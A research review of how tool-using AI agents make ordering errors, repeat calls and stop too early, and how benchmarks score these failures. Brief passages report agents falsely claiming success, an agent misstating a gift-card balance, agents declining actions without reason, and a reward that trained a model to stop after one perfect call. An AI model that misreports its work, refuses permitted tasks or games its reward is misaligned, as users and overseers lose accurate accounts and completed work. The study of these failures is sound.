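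The explanation is plausible, but it comes from reading example runs rather than counting parallel calls. The Claude scores support it fairly well. Opus scored higher than Sonnet on scenarios with several calls but 10 points lower on state dependency, so its problem seems specific to state dependencies. GPT-4 scored below GPT-3.5 Turbo on both, so part of its deficit may have another cause. Model size alone is a poor predictor, because Haiku, the smallest Claude model, scored below Opus, while GPT-4o almost matched Sonnet.

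The score also does not penalize wasted steps, so a bad parallel call followed by a successful retry should not lower it. This suggests that GPT-4 and Opus often failed to recover from such calls or ran out of turns.

These models are long out of date, but harnesses still run calls concurrently. In the comparison of MCP setups, OpenAI's SDK and LangChain both start all the calls in a response at the same time. Xu and colleagues list race conditions among the main obstacles to stability in long tasks that change data.

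*PeakBench* (2026), which tests whether agents schedule tool calls efficiently, also describes the opposite mistake, in which an agent assumes a dependency that doesn't exist and runs independent calls one after another. This wastes time, whereas missing a real prerequisite can stop the workflow. *PeakBench* identifies real dependencies by changing the order of execution. This method would presumably miss a policy prerequisite, because the software accepts those calls in either order.

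### Access tokens in AppWorld

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that ToolSandbox doesn't test mandatory authentication. AppWorld (Trivedi and colleagues, 2024) does test it. AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Spotify and Venmo, plus two helper apps, with about 100 fictitious users. *Position* (2026), whose experiments use AppWorld, reports that it has 457 APIs and 750 tasks. On average, a task involves 1.8 apps and 9.5 APIs, and some calls use the outputs of others as inputs.

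Most of AppWorld's apps require a login. *PORA* (2026), a study of when agents benefit from more reasoning, instructs its AppWorld agents to retrieve the user's stored passwords, select the one for the app and pass it to the app's `login` function. The function returns an access token, which the agent uses in later calls as proof that it has logged in. Logging in is therefore a data dependency as well as a state precondition, because later calls need the token.

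AppWorld agents write Python programs instead of separate calls, which removes one danger of parallel calling. The lines run in order, so a program can log in on one line and pass the token to another function on the next. However, the agent still writes the whole program before it sees any result.

The token must also come from the right app. In *DAEDALUS* (2026), agents practise on tasks they generate themselves and save short pieces of advice for later. One piece of advice is that a token from one app produces a 401 error (failed authentication) on another. An agent that makes this mistake has skipped the second app's login and also passed a wrong argument, like the agent with the invented order number. Another is to try the user's phone number as the username if the phone app rejects their email address. With this advice saved, the agent doesn't have to relearn it from a failed login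 in every task.

A missing lookup can also look like a pure argument error. In an example from *JudgeMix* (2026), which describes a method for producing agent training data, an agent tries to get song recommendations from a music app. It calls `login` with an `email` parameter, and the app returns an error saying that only `username` and `password` are allowed. A language model acting as judge rejects the program because the agent had not read the function's documentation before calling it. The error stops the program before the next line, which would have requested the recommendations without passing a token.

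The agent can recover easily here because the message lists the correct parameter names. But the agent could have found them in the documentation, so the probe was unnecessary. These AppWorld examples show how login failures arise but not how common they are.

### How often do agents skip a step that the software enforces?

In *CostBench*, Qian, Su and colleagues (2025) counted calls with unmet prerequisites. The benchmark uses 381 queries to test whether agents can find the cheapest way to complete a travel-planning task, such as choosing a hotel. In each task, the agent must identify the user's preferences, search for candidates, filter them in one or more steps, and select one. Some tools carry out one step, while others combine several consecutive steps at a slightly different price.

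The tools pass each other custom data types. For example, the first filter accepts only the type that the search returns, and produces the type that the second filter needs. Qian and colleagues introduced these types to prevent agents from skipping a step by guessing its result. If S is the set of data types the agent has obtained so far, I(T) the types that tool T requires and O(T) the types it produces, a call to T is possible only if

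I(T) ⊆ S

and a successful call changes the set to

S′ = S ∪ O(T)

Qian and colleagues describe a call as inaccessible if it requires a type the agent does not have. Once the agent obtains a type, it keeps it. In their example, an agent searches for locations and then calls the second filter without calling the first, even though its prompt explains the correct sequence.

The following results are for five-step tasks. A repeated call uses a tool again after it has succeeded, and an extra call comes after the agent has reached the goal.

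| Model | Invalid calls (% of all calls) | Inaccessible | Wrong name or parameter | Repeated | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.50 | 347 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 21.26 | 314 | 6 | 16 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 19.96 | 318 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.04 | 53 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 4.22 | 43 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.73 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.91 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
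| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The percentage of invalid calls includes wrong names and parameters as well as missing prerequisites, so it is not a rate of ordering errors. Across the ten models, 1,093 calls were inaccessible because a prerequisite was missing and 49 had a wrong name or parameter, so missing prerequisites account for about 96% of invalid calls. Qwen3-32B is the exception, with 19 wrong names or parameters and no inaccessible calls. The published rate of 0.01% for GPT-5 appears to be a misprint, because the model made one invalid call in about 1,026, or 0.1%.

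Redundant calls were much rarer, with 44 repeated and 9 extra. GPT-5 made 11 of the repeated calls despite its nearly perfect record on prerequisites.

Longer tasks led to more invalid calls for some models and fewer for others. When Qian and colleagues increased the task length from five steps to eight, the rate of invalid calls rose to 1.80% for GPT-5 and from 0.72% to 2.92% for Qwen3-8B, but fell by about half or more for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

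It is hard to tell from these figures how much the errors mattered. GPT-4o made 318 inaccessible calls in 381 tasks, but they may have been concentrated in a minority of runs. We also can't tell from its 90.3% completion rate how often it recovered, because Qian and colleagues exclude runs that never reached the goal state, such as any in which the agent kept making inaccessible calls until it hit the 20-step limit.

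Qian and colleagues blame the errors on poor awareness of progress: models lose track of what they have already obtained. That fits the errors, but the agents were also choosing among many tools with similar names, and some may have just picked the wrong filter.

### When an early call returns a wrong number

An environment can enforce a prerequisite without producing an error message. FuncBenchGen, introduced in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025), is one such environment. It generates functions with meaningless names such as `func_yep`, and the agent must call them to find the value of a target variable. Each function returns the correct number only if it receives exactly the right inputs. Otherwise it returns a random wrong number, which the agent may pass to the next function.

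The functions form a dependency graph that the agent doesn't see, so it has to infer the order by matching codes in the function descriptions. If one function produces a value of `type_beo` with `subtype_dej` and another takes an input with the same codes, the first function's output should be passed to the second. Because the program creates the functions during the test, a model can't have memorized them in training.

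Maekawa and colleagues varied the number of required functions, the depth of the graph and the number of irrelevant functions. They limited each run to twice the minimum number of calls. Their program then checked each call in a fixed order and gave a failing call the first label that applied:

1. Function Not Found: the function does not exist.
2. Wrong Number of Inputs: the call has too many or too few arguments.
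3. Value Not Yet Known: the agent has not yet obtained the value that an input requires.
4. Incorrect Value: the value is already known, but the agent passes a wrong one.

In this report, Value Not Yet Known counts as an ordering error with a data dependency, and Incorrect Value counts as an argument error. A call made too early with an invented input is both, but the checks run in a fixed order, so it is always classified as Value Not Yet Known.

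| Model | Success, 5 required functions (%) | Success, 10 (%) | Success, 20 (%) | Value Not Yet Known (% of errors) | Incorrect Value (% of errors) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5 | 38.2 | 15.0 | 79.6 | 20.4 | 6,054 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5 | 14.4 | 6.0 | 69.1 | 28.3 | 5,756 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.5 | 13.8 | 7.2 | 81.3 | 17.9 | 235 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 7.6 | 4.2 | 66.8 | 33.2 | 13,180 |
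| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 73.2 | 26.8 | 3,597 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 8.2 | 3.8 | 74.0 | 25.8 | 9,472 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.8 | 33.2 | 8,560 |

At least two thirds of every model's errors were calls made too early. A single run can contain many errors, so these shares don't show how many runs were affected. GPT-5's 6,054 errors, for example, came from about 1,150 runs. A low error count also doesn't necessarily mean a model performed well. Gemini 2.5 Flash made only 235 errors because it gave up after about one call, on average, in the runs it failed.

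Two failed GPT-5 runs show how the main error types differ. In one, GPT-5 lacked prerequisites because it never called two of the required functions, and it passed irrelevant values to the target function. The other was an argument error, because GPT-5 had already obtained a correct value from `func_hoj` but passed on a value from the irrelevant function `func_pbb` instead.

With ten required functions, GPT-5 succeeded in nearly 90% of runs when the graph had a depth of one, but in fewer than 30% at depths between four and eight. Irrelevant functions lowered success most when they could take an input from a required function. Limiting GPT-5's reasoning also lowered its success rate. With minimal reasoning and five required functions, it succeeded in more than half of runs when there were no irrelevant functions, but in fewer than 20% when there were any.

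GPT-5 made thousands of early calls in FuncBenchGen but only one in CostBench's five-step tasks. Differences between the tests could explain this. CostBench gives agents the order of steps in the prompt, includes phrases such as "Step1" in tool names, and rejects early calls. FuncBenchGen has none of these aids, and its tasks are often longer. A low rate of early calls on well-labeled tools is therefore weak evidence that a model can work out dependencies itself.

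Maekawa and colleagues also tried a simple remedy, changing each function to return a list of all the values obtained so far along with its own result. The list contained no new information and even included wrong values from failed calls. With five required functions, GPT-5's success rate rose from 62.5% (50 of 80 runs) to 81.3% (65 of 80). Most other models improved too, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained little or did slightly worse.

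The result suggests that many of GPT-5's failures came from losing track of values it already had, rather than from being unable to infer the dependencies. Maekawa and colleagues compared success rates, not error types, so it is unclear whether the list reduced early calls or mainly helped the agent choose among known values.

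## When do agents repeat finished steps or stop too early?

An agent that looks up the same order twice, or ends the conversation before notifying the customer, has lost track of what it has done. GPT-5 improved when each function returned a list of known values, which suggests that this weakness is common. However, published rates of repetition range from under 1% to over 90% of runs, partly because researchers count different things.

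### What counts as a repeat?

An exact repeat is another call to the same tool with the same arguments. Whether it is a mistake depends on what the first call returned and what has changed since. In the kettle example, the possibilities include these:

| Kind | Example | Needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Justified retry | The order lookup timed out, so the agent tries again | yes |
| Justified re-read | The agent checks again whether a pending refund has gone through | yes |
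| Repeat after success | The agent already has the order details and looks them up again | no |
| Extra call after the goal | The customer has the money and the message, and the agent consults the refund policy once more | no |
| Loop | The lookup finds nothing, and the agent sends the same query six more times | no |

Calls to the same tool with different arguments are even harder to interpret. *EmailBench* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, notes that the agent may be paging through results, fetching several records, retrying, or making a change more than once. Consecutive calls of this kind occurred in 23.9% of failed runs by GPT-5.2 and 70.1% of failed runs by one GPT-5.5 configuration. These figures don't measure waste, because they would also count an agent reading an inbox page by page.

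The simplest rule for exact repeats looks only at the calls. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TOOLMATH*, label a run with "Repeated Call" if the agent calls the same tool with the same arguments two or more times. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, compare the results as well. If a_t is the call at step t, o_t its result, and κ a function that removes differences in formatting, then step t is a repeat when

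(κ(a_t), o_t) = (κ(a_i), o_i) for some earlier step i

They call a single repeat a loop. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts a loop from the third time an agent takes the same action in the same state. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, detects one only after the same action has produced the same result four times in a row.

Comparing the results of repeated calls avoids counting many justified re-reads as redundant. Chen and colleagues found that 29.9% of an untrained Qwen3-8B model's repeated calls returned something new, and a rule that ignored results would have wrongly counted these as redundant. Their own rule still counts a second check on a refund as redundant if the refund is still pending, though that check may be sensible.

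Agents can also keep retrying a failing step without making the same call twice. In *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026), Sonnet and GLM kept submitting variants of a computation that could not finish in time. After a failed call, their next call succeeded only 16% and 26% of the time, compared with 69 to 77% for the best models, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

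*PrefixGuard* (2026) reviewed 500 failed runs from four benchmarks using a looser rule that catches such cases. In 119 runs, agents tried at least twice to fix a problem that persisted. The environment rejected two or more calls for invalid arguments or operations in only 23 runs. The reviewers could not assess 147 runs, so both figures may be too low.

### When does a repeat do harm?

Most repeats in these studies are searches or calculations, which take time and money but change nothing. In the main setting of Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B runs with at least one repeat averaged 6.5 repeats. These runs also took 10.5 more actions than runs without repeats, and added 11,000 tokens to the record.

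A second refund is different because it costs the shop another 40 dollars. The more careful rule, which also compares results, would miss it if the first refund returned the identifier R42 and the second returned R43, because the results differ. The rule that looks only at calls would catch it, but would also flag a legitimate second refund for another kettle on the same order. To tell a mistaken refund from a legitimate one, a grader has to know whether the call changes anything and how many times the customer wanted the change.

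None of these studies measured how often agents duplicate a payment, booking or message. *EmailBench* lists repeated changes among the possible explanations for repeated calls, but its count doesn't separate them from harmless paging. The loop rates below therefore mostly measure wasted work.

### How often do agents repeat calls?

Choi and colleagues built their benchmark by turning worked solutions to competition mathematics problems into small Python functions. It has 7,699 questions and 12,369 tools. For each of three models, they sampled 100 failed runs and labeled every kind of error they found. In these runs, the agent had the right tools plus five irrelevant ones from the same area of mathematics.

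GPT-4o-mini repeated a call in 67 of its 100 failed runs, more than either Llama 3-8B or Qwen 2.5-7B did. The functions are deterministic, so the repeats could not have returned anything new. The prompt, printed in a later version of the paper, also forbids calling a tool twice with the same arguments. When a model repeats a call, the harness returns the stored result with a reminder not to repeat it.

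Choi and colleagues labeled only failed runs, so there are no figures from successful runs for comparison. Over 90% of the failed runs also contained a reasoning error, which could have caused both the repetition and the wrong answer. All three models are small and old.

Newer models can repeat themselves too, but it depends heavily on how they plan. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, gave four models questions to answer from knowledge bases or Wikipedia. In one condition the model chose one call at a time after seeing the previous result. In the other it wrote a complete plan first and made a new one only if a call failed. The table gives the percentage of tasks with at least one exact repeat, along with accuracy, for two of the five datasets:

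| Model | Dataset | Repeats: one step at a time | Repeats: full plan | Accuracy: one step at a time | Accuracy: full plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | GraphQ | 35.8 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 74.9 |
| | HotpotQA | 45.5 | 5.9 | 51.9 | 54.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | GraphQ | 3.1 | 0.3 | 70.2 | 70.4 |
| | HotpotQA | 39.5 | 6.3 | 59.3 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GraphQ | 1.4 | 0.8 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| | HotpotQA | 0.6 | 0.6 | 60.4 | 57.2 |
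| Qwen3-235B | GraphQ | 1.1 | 1.6 | 59.4 | 62.0 |
| | HotpotQA | 0.4 | 1.5 | 61.5 | 51.7 |

Gemini-3-Flash typically repeated a call right after it failed or returned nothing. In one run, it searched for the occupations of the director John Schlesinger, got an error, and sent the same query again. The researchers then made the HotpotQA search tool return only its top document, so more searches failed. The model's repeat rate rose to 66.9% when it worked one step at a time and to 13.9% when it worked from a full plan.

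Otani and colleagues suggest that an agent that must rewrite its whole remaining plan is more likely to change its approach, while an agent choosing only the next step tends to try the same thing again. This would explain Gemini's results, but GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-235B almost never repeated a call under either condition, so planning one step at a time doesn't cause repetition by itself. The older GPT-4.1-mini also repeated far less than GPT-5-mini on HotpotQA, which makes it hard to argue that repetition fades as models improve.

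A model can also be good at choosing tools and still repeat itself. In *Stop Going in Circles*, the decision model Jev-1.13.0 picked the right tool in all 200 cases of a test where it had to make a single choice from a few documented tools. On interactive tasks, which were not API tasks, it took an identical step for a third time in 44 of 134 household tasks from ALFWorld, 64 of 100 map-reading tasks and 51 of 100 cooking tasks.

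### Is the agent forgetting?

Long runs produce more text than a model can take in at once, so harnesses often replace older parts of the record with a summary. Chen and colleagues tested how this affects repetition on CodeGym, a set of tasks that agents solve through series of tool calls. With its full history, Qwen3-8B repeated a call in 29.0% of runs. The rate rose to 57.3% when the harness summarized the history every time it exceeded 4,096 tokens, and to 64.7% with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Three Gemini models also repeated more under summarization. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate with the full history but the largest relative increase, by a factor of 2.9.

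To check that the missing record caused the repetition, the researchers reconstructed 300 histories up to the point where the agent chose its next action. They made two versions of each history, one with the latest completed call and one without it, and sampled eight next actions from each version. The agent repeated the call 3.3% of the time when the record was present and 48.8% of the time when it was missing.

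Some of these repeats are hard to blame on the agent. If the summary omits an order number, the agent has to look it up again. Omitting a refund is dangerous, though, because an agent with no record of the payment could well pay again.

Forgetting is only part of the explanation, because the model often fails to use information it has. Under summarization, 25.2% of runs repeated a call that was still in the context word for word. Summaries that explicitly listed past actions did not help much, with repeat rates between 52.0% and 62.7%.

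In one CodeGym task, the agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server, got a set of coordinates, and searched again without marking that server as visited, so the search returned the same coordinates. The agent did this three times. The underlying fault is the missing step, which is close to an ordering error because the agent needed to mark the server as visited before searching for the next one.

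Other agents repeat a call because they fail to detect that they have finished. *RADAgent* (2026), a system that runs genetics software with open models, reports that its model tended to repeat a tool call when it should have ended the task. The harness responded by prompting the model to write its summary. It did this 14 times in 6 sessions, and the repetition stopped 12 times. The other two times, the agent continued until it reached the call limit. This is thin evidence that failing to stop and stopping too soon can both come from misjudging whether the work is complete.

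### Do repeats cause failure?

Runs with repeats fail more often. Chen and colleagues compared six Qwen3 and Gemini models and found an average failure rate of 59.5% for runs with a repeat and 33.4% for runs without one. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of runs with a repeat and 12% of those without, while Qwen3-8B failed 85% and 68%. In *Stop Going in Circles*, 61 of the 64 map-reading tasks with repetition failed.

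This doesn't show that the repeats caused the failures. Hard tasks are more likely to fail anyway, and they produce longer runs with more chances to repeat a step. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found the opposite pattern in one set of agents. Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones, perhaps because going back over earlier steps is a normal part of an investigation.

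A better test is to remove the repeats and see whether success rises. Chen and colleagues first used a blocker that refused to run exact duplicate calls and returned the earlier result, without telling the agent what to do instead. Qwen3-8B's success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.3%. In 71.3% of tasks, the model still proposed a call it had already made, compared with 69.8% without the blocker.

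They then trained the models on their own mistakes. Whenever an agent repeated a call and later did something else that wasn't a repeat, the training pushed it toward the later action and away from the repeat. The results on CodeGym, with summarized histories, were:

| Model | Runs with a repeat, before | Runs with a repeat, after | Success, before | Success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% | 6.1% | 25.1% | 25.9% |
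| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% | 12.9% | 37.7% | 44.8% |

The smaller model stopped nearly all its repetition and used about a third as many steps, but it solved hardly any more tasks. Its repeats were apparently more a result of being stuck than a cause of it. The larger model gained 7.1 points and a 14-billion-parameter version gained 7.2, but the training also taught these models to choose better next actions, so the gains may not come from repeating less.

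A variant with more varied training data had a similar effect on AppWorld. Qwen3-8B's repeat rate fell from 73.7% to 40.9%, while its success rate fell from 7.0% to 5.8%. On ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, the repeat rate fell from 96.5% to 83.5%, again without any gain in success. A model that can hardly solve any of a benchmark's tasks will probably repeat steps there, and stopping the repetition won't make it able to solve them.

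### Four ways to end too early

A run can end in several ways before the kettle refund is complete. The agent may pay the refund but stop without telling the customer. It may stop before paying and report that the money is on its way. It may hit an error in the order lookup and tell the customer that it can't help. Or the harness may cut it off during its fortieth call.

Stopping with steps undone and falsely reporting success are both premature completion. Giving up can be the right decision if the obstacle is real, and an honest message at least lets the customer try another way. An agent that runs out of turns hasn't decided to stop, and may have been one call away from finishing. Giving up and running out of turns look similar in the final database, but an agent that gives up needs to be more persistent, while one that runs out of turns needs to waste fewer calls.

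Published error categories often combine different ways a run can end. Choi and colleagues label a run "Incomplete Execution" if it produces no final answer, whether because of a timeout, a loop or the turn limit. Llama 3-8B received this label in 59 of its 100 failed runs and Qwen 2.5-7B in only 8. But Qwen tended to force out an answer, and in 63 runs it continued reasoning without using a tool result when it should have. A low rate of incomplete runs can therefore mean that the agent finishes its work or that it answers whether or not it has finished.

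*Beyond Function Calling* (2026), which tests agents with unreliable tools, sorted failed runs by what the agent did after its first tool error. In 48.6% of them, the agent kept making calls without recovering, and in 26.7% it stopped early or returned an invalid answer. These shares could differ in another set of runs because the cutoff between few and many calls was partly based on the median of the data. Still, when tools are broken, continuing without success appears to be a bigger problem than giving up.

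Agents often run out of turns when they retry a lot. In the SageMath study, three models (DeepSeek 3.2, DeepSeek V4-flash and Kimi) averaged 13 to 14 turns, close to the whole budget. *APEX-SWE* (2026), a software engineering benchmark, attributes 12% of failure signals on its log-analysis tasks to exhausted turns. In the same benchmark, nearly half of DeepSeek V3.2's calls to a file-viewing tool failed because of badly formatted arguments. Each failure used up a step and led to another attempt, until the agent could no longer complete the diagnosis.

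Agents can also stop too early out of caution. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) reports that when simulated users were unsure what they wanted, agents often stopped to wait for clarification of details they could have worked out themselves. A language model classified the failures, and it found wrong tool sequences more often than early stops. In SafeActBench, agents also often declined an action before establishing a reason to decline it.

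None of these counts distinguishes a false report of success from an admission of failure. Telling them apart requires comparing the agent's last message with the state of the environment. *EmailBench* similarly warns that, for failed runs in which the agent made no calls, the call count doesn't show what the agent intended.

### When a wrong argument ends the run

*Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, March 2026), a study at Amazon, has the most detailed breakdown of early stops. It used ComplexFuncBench, which has 1,000 travel requests covering hotels, flights, car rentals, attractions and taxis, with an average of 3.26 steps per request. To price a rental car, for example, the agent has to find the coordinates of the pickup point, search for cars there, and pass a vehicle's ID to a third function.

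The main score, turn accuracy, is the share of all turns that the agent gets right before its first mistake. A turn may contain several calls, and each must have the right function name and exactly the right argument values. An untrained Qwen3-8B scored 34.4%.

Cheng and colleagues trained the model in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learned to imitate correct trajectories. In reinforcement learning with a method called GRPO, it made its own attempts and received a reward for each. Half of the reward depended on whether the individual calls were valid. The other half measured the sequence:

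R_orch = (1/|V|) · Σ_{i∈V} 1[i is matched] · Π_{(j,i)∈E} 1[μ(j) < μ(i)]

V is the set of required calls and E is the set of arrows in the dependency graph. The function μ gives the position of the agent's first call to the right function for a step, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A required call earns credit only if the agent made it after making every call it depends on. In the kettle example, an agent that stops after A B C D gets 0.8 because it completed four of the five steps. The arrows cover only data dependencies, so an agent that issued a refund before the policy check would lose no credit.

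Turn accuracy improved only when training combined the call reward with the sequence reward. On the same 100 requests used for training, it rose from 37.5 to 52.1% with both rewards, stayed at 37.5% with the sequence reward alone, and fell to 32.2% with the call reward alone. The call reward averages over the calls that the agent makes, so an agent that makes one perfect call and stops gets the maximum reward. The model trained on the call reward alone made nearly perfect calls but matched only 15.3% of the calls in the reference trajectories, as one would expect if it had learned to stop early.

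Training on separate, synthetic requests brought much smaller changes. On the full benchmark, turn accuracy was 32.6% after SFT and 36.4% after GRPO with three examples per workflow type. With ten examples per type, GRPO lowered it to 30.2%.

The error analysis has three levels. The first covers all calls that the agent made, the second looks at arguments when the function was right, and the third records what happened just before an incomplete run ended. All figures are percentages:

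| Level | Error | Untrained | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call | Wrong function | 15.0 | 15.3 | 14.8 |
| | Wrong argument | 18.7 | 18.2 | 16.5 |
| Argument | Value taken from the request | 14.7 | 15.8 | 12.7 |
| | Value passed from an earlier call | 7.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Sequence | Stopped after a correct call | 17.2 | 18.9 | 12.7 |
| | Stopped after a wrong function | 12.9 | 28.3 | 16.6 |
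| | Stopped after a wrong argument | 24.8 | 27.7 | 22.1 |

The sequence figures add up to 54.9% for the untrained model, 74.9% after SFT and 51.4% after GRPO, so they are presumably shares of all requests. If so, about 45% of the untrained model's incomplete runs ended after a wrong argument, 23% after a wrong function, and 31% after a correct call.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that stopping after a wrong argument is the dominant failure. This is true of the untrained model and after GRPO, but after SFT slightly more runs stopped after a wrong function. They also write that GRPO reduced every category of incomplete run, although their table shows stops after a wrong function rising from 12.9% to 16.6%. SFT increased these stops the most, more than doubling them, though the model chose a wrong function about as often as before. SFT may have left the model unprepared to recover from its own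 mistakes because the correct trajectories it imitated contained none.

A run shows premature completion in its simplest form only when the model stops after a correct call. In one example, a user asked for two activities and two hotels in Montreal, and the untrained model searched for the hotels but never for activities. In the other incomplete runs, the missing steps followed an earlier error. A metric that counts missing calls would count all of these runs as sequence errors, even those where the first error was an incorrect argument.

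The exact matching of arguments probably contributes to these early stops. In another example, a user wanted anime activities in Tokyo, or in Osaka if Tokyo had none. The model searched for "Tokyo anime" when the reference query was "Anime, Tokyo", and the search failed, though a live search engine might have understood either phrase. During training, the environment answers from a store of over 100,000 recorded responses and returns an error such as "No results found" for any call it doesn't contain. An agent that believes such a message has some reason to stop, but in this case the user had asked for Osaka as a fallback.

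### Values from the request and values from earlier calls

The second level of the table covers cases where the model chose the right function but may have filled in wrong values. Before training, the model got values wrong almost twice as often when it had to extract them from the user's request (14.7%) as when it had to pass them on from an earlier result, which is a data dependency (7.9%). After SFT, it got them wrong more than three times as often. Cheng and colleagues infer that understanding the request is harder than passing values between calls.

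In FuncBenchGen, by contrast, most errors were calls made too early. Differences between the tasks may explain this. FuncBenchGen hides its dependencies, while in ComplexFuncBench it is fairly clear where to get the vehicle ID that a travel function needs. ComplexFuncBench also requires the agent to turn phrases such as "Halloween 2024" into exact dates.

Early stopping also affects the comparison, because an agent can get a value from the request wrong in its first call but has to reach a later call before it can get a value from an earlier result wrong. If a run ends after a mistaken first call, we can't tell whether the agent would have passed the next value correctly. The runs that continue may be the easier ones, so 7.9% probably understates how often the model would fail if it attempted every dependent call. All these figures come from one model with 8 billion parameters, so the ratio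 could be quite different for a current frontier model.

### Repetition and early stopping in systems of several agents

Many writers on these failures use terms developed for teams of agents. Cemri and colleagues introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) in 2025. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), its dataset has over 1,600 annotated records from seven multi-agent frameworks, including AutoGen, ChatDev and CrewAI. MAST has 14 kinds of failure in three categories, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) lists as system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the work.

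MAST lists step repetition under system design, along with failure to recognize that the task is complete. It lists premature termination under verification, along with missing or incorrect checks, which treats an early stop as an error that a proper final check should have caught. A single agent could apply the same idea by comparing its finished calls with the request before answering, which would have exposed the missing activities in Montreal.

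We can't infer much about a single agent from how often these failures occur in a team. In a team, one agent may repeat a step because another did it and never passed on the result, and a task may end early because each agent assumed that another would finish it. Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone won't remove such failures, because a badly organized team can fail even if its members are capable.

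Sometimes the software that runs the agents causes these errors. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) collects problems that developers reported in multi-agent frameworks. A Flowise user found that a chain of agents stopped after the first one, and an AutoGen user found that the program kept running after the receiving agent had ended the conversation. In a log, the Flowise failure could look just like premature completion, although no model had caused the stop.

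## What do success rates and final-state checks miss?

A success rate is the share of tasks on which an agent passes a test. Agent benchmarks often test the outcome, so making calls in the wrong order lowers the rate only if it changes the final answer or final state.

### How outcome scoring works

Benchmarks commonly check an agent's result in three ways. They compare the final database with the expected one, run assertions (small functions that each test one condition, such as whether a phone has service), or match the agent's answer against a known one, either as a whole or by searching it for the required text.

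τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of customer service, combines the first method with the third. The agent talks to a customer of an airline or an online shop, played by a language model. It has a written policy in its prompt and tools that read and change a database. Each task comes with a list of correct calls, the golden actions. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline tasks and their scoring, describes the procedure:

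1. The scoring program runs the golden actions on a fresh copy of the starting database.
2. It compares the result with the database that the agent left behind.
3. It checks that the agent told the customer every fact the task requires.

The score is the product of two conditions, each worth 1 if it holds and 0 if not:

reward = 1[D_agent = D_golden] · 1[the agent communicated every required fact]

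The golden actions are a reference trajectory, but the score depends only on their effect, so an agent can make other calls, or the same ones in another order, and still get full marks. *AppSci-Bench* also uses an LLM judge to record whether the agent followed the policy, but that judgement doesn't affect the score.

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer has tools too, such as a switch for airplane mode. They list five checks that a task can use: the database, the required facts, assertions, statements about the conversation in plain language, and a check that the trajectory contains certain calls. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) sets out which of them apply in two releases of the benchmark:

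| Domain | Release 0.2.0 (October 2025) | Release 1.0.0 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, 50 tasks | Database and required facts | The same |
| Retail, 114 tasks | Database and required facts | 112 tasks: database and plain-language statements, which an LLM judges; 2 tasks: database only |
| Telecom, 114 tasks | 94 tasks: assertions; 20 tasks: assertions and required calls | The same |

Only 40 of the 114 retail tasks in the newer release include plain-language statements to judge. The other 74 are graded on the database alone, so an agent that makes the refund but forgets to tell the customer would pass them. The newer release also changes some golden actions and customer scenarios without renaming the tasks, so scores from the two releases are hard to compare.

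None of these checks directly tests the order of calls, though a plain-language statement could. The check for required calls tests only whether each call occurs somewhere in the trajectory.

A benchmark can capture some information about order by scoring more often. *Think Before You Act* (2026) explains that in the multi-turn part of BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, the state and the response must match the expected ones after every user turn. A change made one turn too early therefore fails, but within a turn the agent can act in any order that gives the right result.

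### Which errors change the score?

Suppose a program scored the kettle refund by τ-bench's rule. The customer is entitled to the money unless the table shows otherwise, and in those cases the refund's identifier is a required fact.

| What the agent does | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the order before verifying the customer | pass | The database ends up the same |
| Skips the policy check and pays | pass | The refund was due |
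| Skips the policy check and pays, but the kettle did not qualify | fail | The expected database contains no refund |
| Looks up the order six times, then continues correctly | pass | Lookups change nothing |
| Refunds the order twice | fail | The database contains an extra refund |
| Pays but never sends the message | fail | The customer never learns the identifier |
| Makes no calls at all, and the kettle did not qualify | pass, if the task requires no fact | The database is rightly unchanged |

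The score detects missing and duplicate changes, but a loop of lookups doesn't affect it unless the loop uses up the agent's turns. A skipped check counts as an error only when the check would have stopped the action.

Final-state checks also miss attempted changes that the environment rejects. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which tests a second model that approves an agent's actions before they run, describes an agent that tried to cover a $192 fare difference with a gift card. The agent claimed that the card held $200, and the second model accepted this, but the environment rejected the payment because the balance was too low. Another agent tried to use a flight that did not exist on the requested date. Neither call changed the database, and both tasks received full marks in all four trials.

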